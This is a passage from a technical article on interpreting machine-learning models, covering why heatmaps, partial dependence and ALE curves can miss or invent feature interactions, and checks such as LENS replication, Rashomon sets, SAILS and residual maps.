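The worst model has the same default heatmap as the perfect model. The model with an R² of 0.59 has a wrong default heatmap but a perfect averaged heatmap. A reader therefore can't tell from R² which of a model's surfaces to trust, or work out R² from a surface.

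### Few rows and noisy outcomes

Interactions are harder to estimate than main effects from the same rows. If each quarter of the square of x1 and x2 contains m rows and the noise has standard deviation σ, the main effect of x1 is a difference between the means of two halves with 2m rows each, so its standard error is σ/√m. The interaction is a difference between two differences, each using half the rows, so its standard error is 2σ/√m.

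For f = 10·x1 + 5·x2 + 2·x1·x2, the difference between the halves is 10, and the interaction contrast is 2 with twice the standard error. Relative to its standard error, the main effect is therefore 10 times as large as the interaction, so detecting the interaction as clearly takes 100 times as many rows. Doubling the noise quadruples the rows needed for either.

The shortage is worse when an interaction exists only in a rare group. If the switch in the running example were on in 2% of 1,000 rows, only 20 rows would show the interaction, about five in each quarter. Missing it would also add little to the model's overall error. A model that learned only x1 would still have an R² of 0.90, although its heatmap at x3 = 1 would be wrong almost everywhere.

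### Penalties and tuning

Many algorithms penalise complexity so that they don't fit noise, and penalties tend to hit interactions hardest. Ridge regression, for example, adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the training error. With independent inputs, it multiplies the coefficient of a term with variance v by about

n·v / (n·v + λ)

where n is the number of rows. On [−1, 1], x1 has a variance of 1/3 and the product x1·x2 has a variance of 1/9. With 90 rows and λ = 10, ridge keeps three quarters of each main effect but only half of the interaction, so the fit is roughly 7.5·x1 + 3.75·x2 + x1·x2. Rescaling the columns to equal variance removes this handicap, but analysts often forget to rescale product terms.

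Boosted trees have a similar bias. The SHAP tutorial *Fitting a Linear Simulation with XGBoost* fits XGBoost to 10,000 simulated rows in which the outcome is linear in ten inputs. The fitted curves flatten at both ends, where rows are scarce, and weak effects appear as step functions. A product such as x1·x2 is largest in the corners of a heatmap, so flattening there removes the part of the surface where the interaction is easiest to see.

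Tuning on overall error can also select a model without interactions, and for prediction that may be the right choice. Suppose f = 10·x1 + 5·x2 + 2·x1·x2 again, with eight irrelevant inputs added and noise variance equal to the variance of f, 42.1. Including the interaction lowers the expected squared error by 0.44, or about 1%. But an analyst who doesn't know which pair interacts has to add all 45 pairs, and each extra coefficient raises the error of a least-squares fit by about σ²/n. With 1,000 rows, the 45 pairs add about 1.9 to the error and remove only 0.44. Cross-validation would correctly choose the additive model, and its heatmap would show no interaction. Including all the pairs would reduce the error only above about 4,300 rows.

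### Shallow and greedy trees

The depth of the trees limits which interactions a boosted model can learn. A tree with a single split uses only one input, so a sum of such trees is additive. Trees of depth 2 can represent interactions between pairs of inputs but not among three.

In the running example, the functional ANOVA shows what boosting learns at each tree depth, given enough data. Trees of depth 1 learn only x1. Depth 2 adds the only nonzero pair term and gives x1 + 1.6·x1·x2, which omits x3 even though x3 is in the data. Depth 3 is the smallest depth that can recover f. At a low depth setting, an ordinary program would therefore produce the two incomplete fits in the table.

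Greater depth isn't always better. In the SHAP tutorial, where the truth is additive, the typical validation error was 0.14 with trees of depth 1 and 0.22 with trees of depth 3. (The commentary calls the deeper model the better fit, but the logged errors are the other way round.)

Deep trees can still miss an interaction because, like the REPID search, they choose their splits greedily. At each step they take the split that most reduces the squared error. Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*, study what happens when two inputs have a pure interaction, meaning that neither has any effect on average. Their main example has six independent inputs, uniform on [0, 1]:

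f = 10·(x1 − 0.5)·(x2 − 0.5) + x3 + x4 + x5 + x6

Splitting on x1 at any threshold gives two groups with the same mean outcome, apart from noise, so the split appears useless. Splitting on x3 gives an immediate gain. The tree therefore keeps splitting on x3 to x6 and rarely on x1 or x2. If it did split x1 at 0.5, x2 would have an average slope of −2.5 in one half and +2.5 in the other, steeper than for any other input, so x2 would be the obvious next split.

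Blum and colleagues compared random forests with three variants. Extremely randomised trees pick thresholds at random. Interaction forests can also split on two inputs at once, such as "both high or both low" against the rest. Random split forests make a random split followed by greedy ones, try several such combinations and keep the best. The researchers trained each method on 500 rows and used cross-validation to choose its settings from 200 combinations. The table gives the average squared distance between each method's predictions and the true function.

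| True function | Random forest | Extremely randomised | Random split | Interaction forest | Guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main example, 6 inputs | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 1.03 |
| 5·(x1 − 0.5)·(x2 − 0.5) + 5·x3, 4 inputs | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 2.26 |
| Two nearly pure interactions, 30 inputs | 1.34 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 2.16 |
| The same interactions plus main effects, 30 inputs | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 8.06 |

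In the main example, the random forest removed only half of the variance. Even with 1 million rows, its error was larger than that of the two best variants with 5,000.

The function with four inputs is the more worrying case for someone reading heatmaps. The forest's R² against the true function was 0.92, which most analysts would accept, but its error of 0.188 exceeds the variance of the interaction, 0.174. A model that had learned 5·x3 exactly and nothing about x1 and x2 would have had a smaller error. The forest's heatmap of x1 and x2 may have been little more than noise.

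The last two rows of the table suggest that forests can learn an interaction when the interacting inputs also have main effects, because these lead the splits to those inputs. The running example suits trees for this reason. A greedy tree with plenty of data splits on x1 first, then on x2, and then on the switch, which gives the largest gain at that point. *Provable Boolean Interaction Recovery from Tree Ensemble obtained via Random Forests* (2021) supports this reading with a proof that an algorithm can recover interactions from a forest's decision paths when the outcome jumps as several inputs all cross their thresholds. Such an interaction usually leaves a main effect for each input. For example, if the outcome rises by 1 only when x1 and x2 are both below 0.5, splitting on x1 alone already separates a mean of 0.5 from a mean of 0.

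Neural networks have no greedy splitting step, so this obstacle doesn't affect them. In the GADGET test described earlier, a small network trained on 500 rows learned an interaction that reversed a slope.

### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on many tables. TabPFN, the best known, was trained only on synthetic tables. The user supplies labelled rows as context, and the network predicts the target values for new rows without further training. Recent tests suggest that these models miss fewer interactions than boosted trees on small datasets.

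In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (November 2026), Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compared two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three kinds of boosted trees and the elastic net, a penalised linear regression. They simulated each of 48 settings 50 times, with 200 or 1,000 rows and 10 or 50 inputs. In a quarter of the settings, the outcome depended only on products of two centred terms, so no input had any effect on its own. The signal had four times the variance of the noise in every setting.

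They report each model's excess error as a share of the variance of the outcome, and on this scale a model that always predicts the mean scores 0.8. Dividing their figures by 0.8 gives the share of the signal that each model missed:

| Model | Linear signal | Sum of curved terms | Products only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 2% | 15% | 27% |
| TabICLv2 | 2% | 16% | 33% |
| CatBoost | 12% | 25% | 50% |
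| LightGBM | 14% | 35% | 66% |
| XGBoost | 15% | 29% | 69% |
| Elastic net | 2% | 89% | 101% |

The boosted trees missed between half and two thirds of the interaction signal, which fits Blum and colleagues' account, since boosting also splits greedily. They might have done better with more tuning, because each was tuned with only ten random settings. The elastic net can't represent a product and did slightly worse than guessing the mean. Even TabPFN-3 missed more than a quarter of the signal, so a heatmap of its predictions would on average understate these interactions too.

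Models that predicted better didn't always identify the right inputs more accurately. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen ranked inputs by refit importance, using 1,000 rows and 50 inputs with a correlation of 0.9 within pairs, and compared the top-ranked inputs with those that truly mattered. In the settings with products only, about 67% of the top-ranked inputs belonged there for TabPFN-3, 57% for TabICLv2 and 75% for the boosted trees.

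Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, varied the causes of failure one at a time. All inputs were yes-or-no, and the outcome was a sum of at most three terms, each involving up to three inputs. The first experiment varied the number of training rows from 20 to 500, the second raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.1 to 2, and the third used 400 rows with one to three active terms out of 32,768 possible ones. TabPFN did well in all three, especially the third. Its competitors were ridge regression, a random forest, nearest neighbours and an explainable boosting machine, mostly with default settings, which favours a model that needs no tuning.

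They also tested whether the interactions that TabPFN finds are useful in real data. For each of 35 regression datasets, they extracted the strongest interactions from TabPFN and added them as terms to an explainable boosting machine. They compared nine ways of choosing the added terms, ranking them by the resulting error. With one interaction allowed, the interactions from TabPFN had an average rank of 1.8, against 3.6 for FAST, the machine's usual selection method. With eight, the average ranks were closer, at 4.2 and 4.9, presumably because most methods had by then included the terms that mattered.

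One of their datasets, 1,538 advertisements for used Fiat 500 cars, shows how missing an interaction would change a heatmap. TabPFN's list included a three-way interaction among longitude, latitude and model type, and the price map for sport models differed from the map for the others. FAST considers only pairs of variables, so a model built on its choices would show the same interaction of longitude and latitude for every model type, much as the fit that ignored x3 did in the running example.

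Some evidence suggests that TabPFN computes products internally instead of approximating them only in its output. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports experiments with probes, which are simple models trained to predict a given quantity from a network's internal activity. While TabPFN fitted outcomes of the form a·b + c, probes recovered the product a·b, mainly from its middle layers. But a probe can find a quantity that the network doesn't use, so the heatmap still needs its own check.

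Jia and colleagues warn that TabPFN's mistakes, including spurious interactions, can pass into a simpler model built from it.

### How far an averaged curve is from the truth

The errors so far come from the model. An averaged curve or surface has further errors from the rows used for the averaging. Heiß and colleagues separate the sources in an analysis published in March 2026. Suppose an analyst could collect a new dataset, retrain the model and redraw the partial dependence curve many times. The average squared distance between the drawn curve and the partial dependence of f, at a value x of the displayed input, is then

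error = (model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

- Model bias is the model's systematic error, averaged over the other inputs. Overestimates at some settings can cancel underestimates at others.
- Estimation bias can appear when the analyst averages over the same rows that trained the model. For partial dependence, it is zero on held-out rows.
- Model variance measures how much the curve changes when the model learns from a different sample.
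- Estimation variance arises because the analyst averages over n rows instead of the whole population. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Model variance has an upper limit. Write Var_F for the variance across retrained models and E_c for the average over the other inputs c. Then

Var_F[PD(x)] ≤ E_c[Var_F(f̂(x, c))]

The curve is therefore at least as stable as the model's predictions are on average, and it can be much more stable if the errors at different settings of c cancel.

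A centred partial dependence curve varies from one sample of rows to another only because of the displayed input's interactions in f̂. If f̂ has none, every row's centred ICE curve is the same, and even a few rows give the exact average. A model that has missed all of an input's interactions will therefore produce an unusually steady curve, so steadiness across random subsets of the rows is no evidence that the model is right.

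ALE curves have the same four sources of error. Dividing the input into bins also adds a bias that vanishes as the bins get narrower. The estimation variance depends on the number of rows in each bin, so with n rows split evenly among K bins, it is proportional to K/n.

Heiß and colleagues tested this on three known functions with 1,250 or 10,000 rows. They used XGBoost and a spline model with pairwise interactions, each in a well-tuned and a deliberately overfitted version. They drew the curves in three ways. The first trained the model on all the rows and averaged its predictions over the same rows. The second trained on 80% of the rows and averaged over the other 20%. The third used cross-validation, training five models, averaging each one's predictions over the fifth of the data it hadn't seen, and then averaging the five curves. The table gives the total variance of the curve for one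 interacting input, with XGBoost and 1,250 rows.

| Curve and model | Training rows | Held-out rows | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, tuned | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| Partial dependence, overfitted | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.046 |
| ALE, tuned | 0.034 | 0.094 | 0.030 |
| ALE, overfitted | 1.02 | 4.66 | 0.66 |

Estimating effect curves from held-out rows gave the worst results in every case. The 80% split leaves fewer rows for training and far fewer for averaging, which affects ALE most because each bin needs its own rows. Reusing the training rows could in theory introduce bias, but in the simulations the bias was negligible, even for overfitted models. Training rows can inflate permutation importance because it is calculated from the outcomes, which effect curves don't use.

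Cross-validation had the lowest variance because averaging five models smooths out the differences between them. The reduction was large for overfitted models and small for tuned ones. An auditor should still be careful with it, since the curve averages five models that nobody has deployed.

Averaging over more rows can't correct a model's bias. One of the functions was x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2, with a correlation of 0.9 between the inputs. The tuned XGBoost model's partial dependence curve for x1 had a squared error of 0.30 on held-out rows, about 96% of it from bias. With eight times as many rows, the error was still 0.18. The spline model, whose form could match the function, had an error of 0.009 with the smaller sample.

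The simulations covered only one-input curves, two kinds of model and at most seven inputs. Heatmaps divide the same rows among more cells, so ALE heatmaps are probably even more sensitive to sample size than ALE curves.

### The error of a single slice

The same reasoning gives the error of a conditioned surface. A slice at held values u plots f̂(s, u) for the displayed pair s, and it averages over nothing. Both estimation terms disappear, which leaves

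error = b(s, u)² + v(s, u)

where b is the model's average error at that point across retrainings and v is the variance of its prediction there. The question of training rows or held-out rows hardly arises, because the rows matter only through the choice of u, which a caption can state.

Without averaging, nothing cancels. For any fitted model, the squared error of the averaged surface can't exceed the average squared error of the slices:

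(E_c[f̂ − f])² ≤ E_c[(f̂ − f)²]

The error of a model's slices can be much larger than the error of its averaged surface. For the model that ignored x3, the slices have errors of 0.28 and 0.64, which average 0.43 over the rows, while the averaged surface has no error. For the model that learned only x1, the average slice error is 0.71 and the averaged surface has an error of 0.28.

The inequality concerns the average slice, so a particular slice can be better or worse than the averaged surface. Suppose a model of the running example fits the rows with the switch on and off separately, and learns both surfaces without bias. The variance of each slice is then inversely proportional to the number of rows behind it. If the averaged surface has a variance of 1, the slice with the switch off has a variance of 1.7 and the slice with the switch on has 2.5. If the switch were on in only 1% of rows,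 the variances would be 1.01 with it off and 100 with it on.

The default of medians and modes is convenient, and it also tends to give a slice with less variance than a rare setting would, because common values usually have more rows behind them. This argument fails when the separate medians combine into a point with few rows nearby, like 1 January in a heatmap of warm days, where b and v are both likely to be large.

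The averaged surface can be the worse choice for some readers even when its error is smaller. For the salesperson with one customer, an exact average over other customers could be less accurate than a noisy slice.

An analyst can reduce the variance of a slice as Heiß and colleagues do for curves, by training five models on different parts of the data and averaging their predictions at the same u. Averaging does not reduce bias, so if all five models have trees of depth 2, their average will also miss the three-way interaction.

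### Plots of tuning results

Data from a hyperparameter search has more deliberate gaps than most datasets. Bayesian optimisation, a common method, trains a model with a few hyperparameter settings and fits a second regression model, the surrogate, to predict the scores of untried settings. It then tries a setting where the surrogate predicts a good score or is very uncertain, updates the surrogate with the result and repeats. Analysts later plot the surrogate to see which hyperparameters mattered.

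*Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots* (Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) points out that hyperparameter optimization concentrates on promising regions, so the trials are a biased sample and the plots may be biased too. For example, suppose 90 of 100 trials of two hyperparameters fall in a square that covers a fifth of each range. The other 96% of the space has only ten trials. Even at the best value of one hyperparameter, four fifths of the other's range lies outside the square, so a partial dependence curve that averages over the whole range depends mostly on predictions made where the model had little data. The model could easily fail to learn an interaction outside the square.

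One remedy for unreliable partial dependence curves is to draw confidence bands around them, using the surrogate's estimate of its own uncertainty. The bands widen where trials are scarce. Another remedy is to split the hyperparameter space into sub-regions and draw a separate curve in each, so that the curve for the well-explored region doesn't depend on the rest. The bands can still mislead, because a surrogate with the wrong form can produce a narrow band around a wrong curve.

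The centre of a heatmap sliced at the best setting found should be reliable, because the search has put most of its trials nearby. Towards the edges, the displayed hyperparameters are further from those trials, and the colours again show guesses.

Importance scores for hyperparameters have the same weakness. A standard method, f-ANOVA, fits a surrogate such as a random forest and divides its variance among the hyperparameters, so a hyperparameter can score high merely because some of its values give terrible results. A later method, PED-ANOVA, uses only the best trials and measures how much a hyperparameter's distribution changes between, say, the best 10% and the best 1%. Its scores describe the region that practitioners care about, but not what happens elsewhere.

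Baba, Ozaki and Watanabe (2026), in *Conditional PED-ANOVA*, found another problem when some hyperparameters exist only for certain values of others, such as a number of layers that exists only if the search has chosen a neural network instead of a tree model. They prove that the older score for a dependent hyperparameter is always at least as high as the score for the choice that activates it. The number of layers could therefore look important only because neural networks did better than trees. Their version counts only the variation among trials where the hyperparameter exists with the same range, and attributes the rest to the choice of algorithm.

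### Is a misleading plot the model's fault?

Zhu and Apley respond to many of these complaints by arguing that when poor tuning or poor data produces a bad model, misleading scores are "a problem with f(x) itself" and not with the scoring method. A scoring method can only be expected to describe the given model accurately. The SHAP tutorial takes the same view of its step-shaped curves, which correctly describe a model that didn't learn a smooth line.

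The reply is right about the additive fit with an R² of 0.989. That model has no interaction, so any summary faithful to f̂ must show none.

Both incomplete fits in the running example are poor, but whether the surface misleads the reader depends on the method used to draw it. When the model ignores x3, the averaged surface is exactly right and both slices are wrong. When the model has learned only x1, the default slice is exactly right and the averaged surface is wrong. The analyst can't use these results to pick the better method, since that would require knowing f.

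The reply that poor predictions are only the model's problem fails for extrapolation. In Heiß and colleagues' simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the same tuned XGBoost models gave a squared error of 0.28 for the partial dependence curve of x1 and 0.016 for the ALE curve, both on training rows. Each curve was compared with its own correct target, so the gap isn't due to the curves' different definitions. Much of it comes from evaluating the model at combinations of inputs that were rare in the training data. Zhu and Apley accept this point in practice, because they require a good score to avoid extrapolation, which would be unnecessary if poor predictions away from the data were only the model's problem.

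They also attribute bad models too narrowly to "improper modeling practice" or poor data. Blum and colleagues tuned their forests over 200 settings on clean simulated data, but the forests still missed a strong interaction. In the example with 45 possible pairs, cross-validation picks the additive model because it predicts better. The analyst was not careless in either case, and neither heatmap looks suspicious.

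## Checking surfaces and scores against other models and the data

A heatmap of an inaccurate model can look as convincing as a heatmap of an accurate one, so an analyst needs to check it against other models of the same data or against the observed outcomes. Without support from one of these checks, a surface from a single fit is weak evidence about the true function f, even if it describes the fitted model f̂ exactly.

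The main reason for caution is that a fitted model has some interaction between nearly every pair of inputs, even when the data have none. Gao and Sun simulated 20,000 rows from additive functions, trained XGBoost on a third of the rows, and listed every pair whose interaction in the model was stronger than a small threshold. Every run listed about three pairs, all of them false, which an analyst could not have discovered from the model alone.

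### Comparing two models trained on separate rows

Gao and Sun's method, LENS, counts an interaction as real if the same algorithm learns it again from different rows, at a strength that matters. It trains only two models, however many inputs there are:

1. Split the rows into three equal parts, called discovery, confirmation and evaluation. Train one model on the discovery rows and another, with the same algorithm, on the confirmation rows.
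2. For each pair of inputs, compute the discovery model's partial dependence on a grid, for example 12 × 12.
3. Double-centre this table, as for the six-cell table in the first section, to leave only the pair effect. The resulting table, r_D, is zero everywhere if the surface is additive.
4. Take the square root of the average squared cell of r_D. This is the pair's strength, a, which is the unnormalised version of H².
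5. Compute the same double-centred table for the confirmation model, r_C, averaging over the evaluation rows.
6. Compute the replication ratio, the share of the first model's pattern that the second model reproduces:

θ = Σ r_D·r_C / Σ r_D²

7. Keep the pair if the reproduced strength, θ·a, is significantly above a floor. The floor is the largest of three numbers: a quarter of a, a quarter of the typical strength over all pairs, and 2% of the standard deviation of the discovery model's predictions.

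Each evaluation row gives a value of the ratio, so a one-sample test gives a p-value for each pair. With 1,225 pairs, about 61 could pass at the 5% level by chance. LENS therefore adjusts the p-values with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false pairs on the list even when the tests depend on one another. A false pair here is one whose pattern the second model doesn't reproduce strongly enough, though the pattern may still be present in f.

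The first section's table with one changed cell shows why the ratio compares patterns as well as strengths. Its double-centred values were +6.7 and −6.7 in the first two rows and −13.3 and +13.3 in the third, which gives a strength of 9.4. Suppose a second model has +10 and −10 in the first row, −10 and +10 in the second, and zeros in the third. Its strength is similar, at 8.2, but the products of matching cells add up to zero, so θ is zero. Both models contain a sizeable interaction between x1 and x2, but the two interaction patterns are uncorrelated.

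### The French insurance example

Gao and Sun applied LENS to 678,013 French motor insurance policies with nine rating factors, which form 36 pairs. In their first random split, the strongest pair in the discovery model was vehicle age and brand, with a strength of 0.151 on the logarithm of the claim rate. The confirmation model reproduced 78% of the pattern, or 0.118, well above the floor of 0.038. Vehicle age and region was the fifth strongest pair, at 0.060, so an analyst who plotted the top five would have included it. The confirmation model reproduced only 3% of its pattern, or 0.002, which was below the floor of 0.015, so LENS dropped the pair.

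In the two tables for vehicle age and region, most of the interaction was in the row for new cars. Both models had a correction for each region in that row, and the corrections were about the same size but didn't match. Each model was trained on only a few hundred to a few thousand new cars per region, and it fitted the random variation in that data. In five random splits, the second model never reproduced more than 21% of the pattern for this pair of variables.

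### Simulations with and without interactions

On ten benchmark functions with 30 inputs, LENS with XGBoost recovered 91% of the material interactions and selected no false pairs. An interaction is material if it moves the function by at least 2% of its spread, which is also the size of the floor in LENS. DIAMOND, which keeps a pair only if it scores better than artificial copies of the inputs, recovered 45% of the material interactions with the same kind of model. Of the 104 true pairs, 40 were not material. Over all 104, LENS found 62% and DIAMOND found 31%.

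The tests without interactions are more relevant to heatmaps. Gao and Sun simulated additive functions with 50 inputs, so any interacting pair that a method returned was a false positive. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which each method returned at least one pair.

| Method | Independent inputs | Some inputs correlated |
|---|---|---|
| LENS | 10% | 5% |
| DIAMOND | 90% | 90% |
| FAST, with the list length chosen on validation data | 30% | 60% |
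| H², compared with 100 refits on additive data | 100% | 100% |

The refits in the last row took far more computation than LENS and still failed. A p-value from ranking the real score among B refits can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1), and correcting for 1,225 pairs requires much smaller p-values. Gao and Sun estimate that keeping three interactions would take about 63,000 refits, or five days on the graphics processor that runs LENS in four minutes. They replaced the ranks with a normal approximation, which accepted many false pairs.

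The check removes false pairs mainly by comparing patterns. When Gao and Sun required both models to exceed the floor but didn't compare the models' tables, every additive run with XGBoost again returned false pairs.

### Patterns that both models share or both miss

When two models are trained on separate rows, their errors from fitting noise are independent, so they cancel on average in the products r_D·r_C. Errors from the learning algorithm remain because both models make them.

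Gao and Sun's example is a small tree. Suppose x1 and x2 each equal −1 or 1 with equal probability and the truth is a·x1 + b·x2. A tree with three leaves splits on x1 and then splits on x2 only where x1 = 1. For x1 = −1 it predicts −a, and for x1 = 1 it predicts a + b·x2. Written as one formula, that is

a·x1 + (b/2)·x2 + (b/2)·x1·x2

The last term is an interaction that the truth doesn't contain. Every large sample gives the same tree, so the replication ratio is 1.

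The floor removes such patterns when they are faint. In the additive simulations with 50 inputs, a neural network without the 2% floor kept an average of 403 of the 1,225 pairs, because two smooth networks closely reproduce each other's tiny artefacts. These false pairs had a median strength of 0.16% of the spread of the predictions, compared with 24% for true pairs in another design. But the floor can't remove a strong artefact. With a = 10 and b = 5, the spurious term in the small tree has a strength of 2.5 and the floor is 0.6, so LENS would keep it. Boosting is safer than a single tree because later trees correct most of the error.

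Correlated inputs cause a similar problem. In one design, the only interaction was between two inputs that each had a noisy copy. XGBoost split the interaction between the originals and the copies in both fits, and LENS returned the true pair with two false ones in 19 of 20 runs. A neural network returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs. Training the second model with a different algorithm might expose more of these artefacts, but Gao and Sun haven't tested this. It would also drop true interactions that only one of the algorithms can learn.

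Replication can't recover an interaction that both models missed. If f is 10·x1 + 5·x2 + 2·x1·x2 and both fits are additive, both double-centred tables are zero, so there is no interaction for LENS to test. Fitting each model on a third of the rows makes this more likely, since interactions take many more rows to detect than main effects. On the insurance data, the list of interactions grew from 6.6 pairs on average with 20,000 policies per model to 12 pairs with 184,000.

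LENS can also miss interactions that averaged surfaces hide. In the running example, f = x1 + 4·x1·x2·x3, where the switch x3 is on in 40% of rows, LENS would keep x1 and x2 but reject both pairs that include x3, even with two perfect models.

### Models that predict almost equally well

LENS varies the rows and keeps the algorithm. Another approach keeps the data and collects many models that predict nearly as well as the best one. This collection is the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Membership needs a tolerance ε, often 5%:

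error of the model ≤ (1 + ε) · error of the best model

Fisher and colleagues introduced the idea of scoring the whole set of well-performing models in a given class. Their measure, model class reliance, is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on an input among those models.

Importance scores can vary widely among models with similar error. Suppose X1 and X2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and the outcome is X1 plus noise of variance 1. The best model is X1 itself, with a mean squared error of 1. The models (X1 + X2)/2 and 1.5·X1 − 0.5·X2 both have an error of 1.05, just within a 5% tolerance. The permutation importance of X1 is 2 in the best model, 0.55 in the average and 4.35 in the third model. For X2 it is 0, 0.45 and 0.45. With 100 held-out rows, an error difference of 0.05 is only about one standard error, so an analyst couldn't reliably tell which of the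 three models is best.

Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, record the importance of every input in every good model. Each model is a point with one coordinate per input, and the points form the cloud. The cloud's shape shows which inputs can replace each other, but the separate ranges of importance for two inputs can't show this.

They applied the method to 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, predicting who would reoffend within two years. Some of the good logistic regressions didn't rely on race at all. Race tended to matter only in models where prior criminal history mattered less. In the models that relied most on race, shuffling race raised the loss by about 5% and shuffling criminal history raised it by 2.5% to 7.5%. In other good models, shuffling criminal history raised the loss by up to 13%. An importance score for race from any one of these models would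 therefore describe only that model.

Some importance scores do hold across the set of good models. In data on coupons for coffee shops, shuffling the variable that marks people who never drink coffee raised the loss by at least 19% in every good model, while sunny weather never mattered.

A wide range shows that the data, at the chosen tolerance, don't determine how much an input matters. A narrow range is less conclusive because it covers only the model class that the analyst searched. If the class is additive, no model in the set can include interactions.

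### Bands around averaged curves

Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025), in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, extend the idea from scores to curves. They train a collection of models, keep those whose performance on test data is within 5% of the best, and average the partial dependence curves of the kept models. To get a band around this average, they repeatedly sample the kept models with replacement, average the curves in each sample, and take percentiles of these averages at every value of the input. The coverage rate is the share of grid points at which the best model's curve lies inside the band.

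Cavus and colleagues tried this on 35 regression datasets with H2O AutoML, a program that trains many kinds of model automatically, allowing up to 20 models and six minutes per dataset. On six datasets, no other model was within 5% of the best. On 15 of the other 29, coverage was below 70%. Coverage also tended to be lower when a larger share of the models was within 5% of the best (a rank correlation of −0.53). They interpret this to mean that explanations vary more when more models perform almost equally well.

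Part of that correlation comes from how they build the band. The band shows the uncertainty of the average curve, so it narrows as the number of models grows, even if the models disagree as much as before. If the curves at some value scatter normally with standard deviation s, the band around the average of m models is roughly ±2s/√m. It would contain any one model's curve about two thirds of the time with 4 models, but less than 40% of the time with 16. With two models, the band runs from one curve to the other and contains both almost automatically. Low coverage alone therefore doesn't measure disagreement. A plot of all the curves, or of the lowest and highest, would be easier to interpret.

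In the example on the energy efficiency of buildings, four models qualified, and their curves for surface area nearly coincided. In the forest fire example, 21 of 22 models qualified. The best model's curve for temperature fell slightly, while the average curve of the qualifying models rose until about 25°C.

In *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms*, a later application, Cavus, Biecek and colleagues (2026) used a band that does show the spread of the models. They trained 100 random forests on random resamples of 34,646 questionnaire responses from Brazil, and drew the band from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the 100 curves at each value. They drew separate curves for subgroups, such as men and women. Age, sex and education had consistent effects across the forests. But all 100 models are forests with the same settings, so the band shows sensitivity to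 the sample of rows but not to the choice of algorithm.

### The same comparison for conditioned surfaces

None of these studies compared conditioned surfaces, but the same method applies to them directly. The analyst fixes the held values u once, draws f̂(s, u) over the displayed pair s for every near-equal model, and adds a second heatmap of the gap between the highest and lowest prediction in each cell. Subtracting each surface's mean first separates differences in shape from differences in height. For 20 models and a 20 × 20 grid, this takes 8,000 predictions, whereas partial dependence with 5,000 rows would take 40 million.

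Two models can have nearly the same averaged surface but very different slices. Suppose the switch x3 in the running example is on in only 2% of rows and the noise has variance 1. A perfect model has a mean squared error of 1, and a model that learned only x1 has 1.036, so both belong to a 5% Rashomon set. At the corner x1 = x2 = 1, the averaged surface is 1.08 for the perfect model and 1 for the other, but the slice at x3 = 1 is 5 for the perfect model and 1 for the other. Their default slices at x3 = 0 are identical. A reader who compared only averaged or default heatmaps would wrongly conclude that the choice of model doesn't matter.

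The replication ratio can also be computed for slices, using the double-centred tables of two models at the same u. The significance test can't be applied to a slice, because it relies on averaging over many evaluation rows and a slice gives only one value. Instead, the analyst can retrain both models on several random splits and check how much the ratio varies.

Agreement between models that perform nearly equally well and were trained on the same rows is weaker evidence than replication on separate rows, because the models may all have fitted the same noise. Disagreement is informative whether or not the models share training rows.

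### Similar accuracy, different interaction shapes

Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026), in *SAILS*, provide evidence that models with similar accuracy can contain quite different interactions. Their method finds which inputs interact with a chosen input xⱼ and what shape each interaction takes. It starts from the small prediction differences that make up an ALE curve:

1. Divide the range of xⱼ into bins. For each row, compute the change in prediction across its own bin and divide by the bin's width, which gives a slope.
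2. Within each bin, fit an additive model that predicts the slope from the other inputs. At a fixed value of xⱼ, only interactions can make the slope vary.
3. Test whether each input's curve in the additive model is flat, combine the p-values across bins, and correct for the number of inputs. Flag inputs with a result below 0.05.

For f̂ = x1³ + x2 + 0.5·x1·x2, the slope in x1 is 3·x1² + 0.5·x2, so within a narrow bin of x1 it varies almost only with x2.

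The main tests applied SAILS to known functions, with 1,000 rows and nine inputs, five of which interacted with x1. SAILS flagged those five and rarely flagged the other three, even one with a correlation of 0.85 with x1. Adding complicated interactions among three inputs slightly increased false alarms. The results were less clear on fitted models. They varied more for XGBoost, and SAILS often flagged every input for a support vector machine.

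Those fitted models had nearly the same accuracy, with a test R² of 0.80 to 0.82 when the inputs were independent. But the spline model fitted smooth interactions close to the true ones, the support vector machine fitted mostly linear ones, and XGBoost fitted step-shaped ones. Heatmaps of the three would have differed despite their similar held-out error.

SAILS describes f̂ and doesn't test whether f contains the same interactions. Its p-values come from predictions, which have no noise, so even a slight interaction can be highly significant. For a model of electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, SAILS flagged all six candidate inputs as interacting with solar radiation, with p-values from 10⁻¹⁰ down to 10⁻²⁵⁰. One would expect this if nearly every pair of inputs interacts slightly in f̂.

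The additive model in step 2 also can't represent three-way interactions. In the running example, the slope in x1 is 1 + 4·x2·x3, and the best additive fit is 1 + 1.6·x2, so SAILS would flag x2 but not the switch x3. However, the fit would explain only 40% of the variation in slope, and Heiß and colleagues recommend checking that share for this reason.

### Residuals over the displayed pair

Checking predictions against observed outcomes can reveal errors that comparing models misses because all the models share them. The simplest check uses residuals on held-out rows. The analyst divides the plane of the two displayed predictors into cells and averages the residuals in each. If f̂ is right over that plane, the averages scatter around zero.

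Take the additive fit from the previous section, f̂ = 10·x1 + 5·x2, where the true function is 10·x1 + 5·x2 + 2·x1·x2 and both inputs are uniform on [−1, 1]. The residual on each row is 2·x1·x2 plus noise. In the quarter of the square where both inputs are positive, each averages 0.5, so the mean residual is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The four quarters have these expected means:

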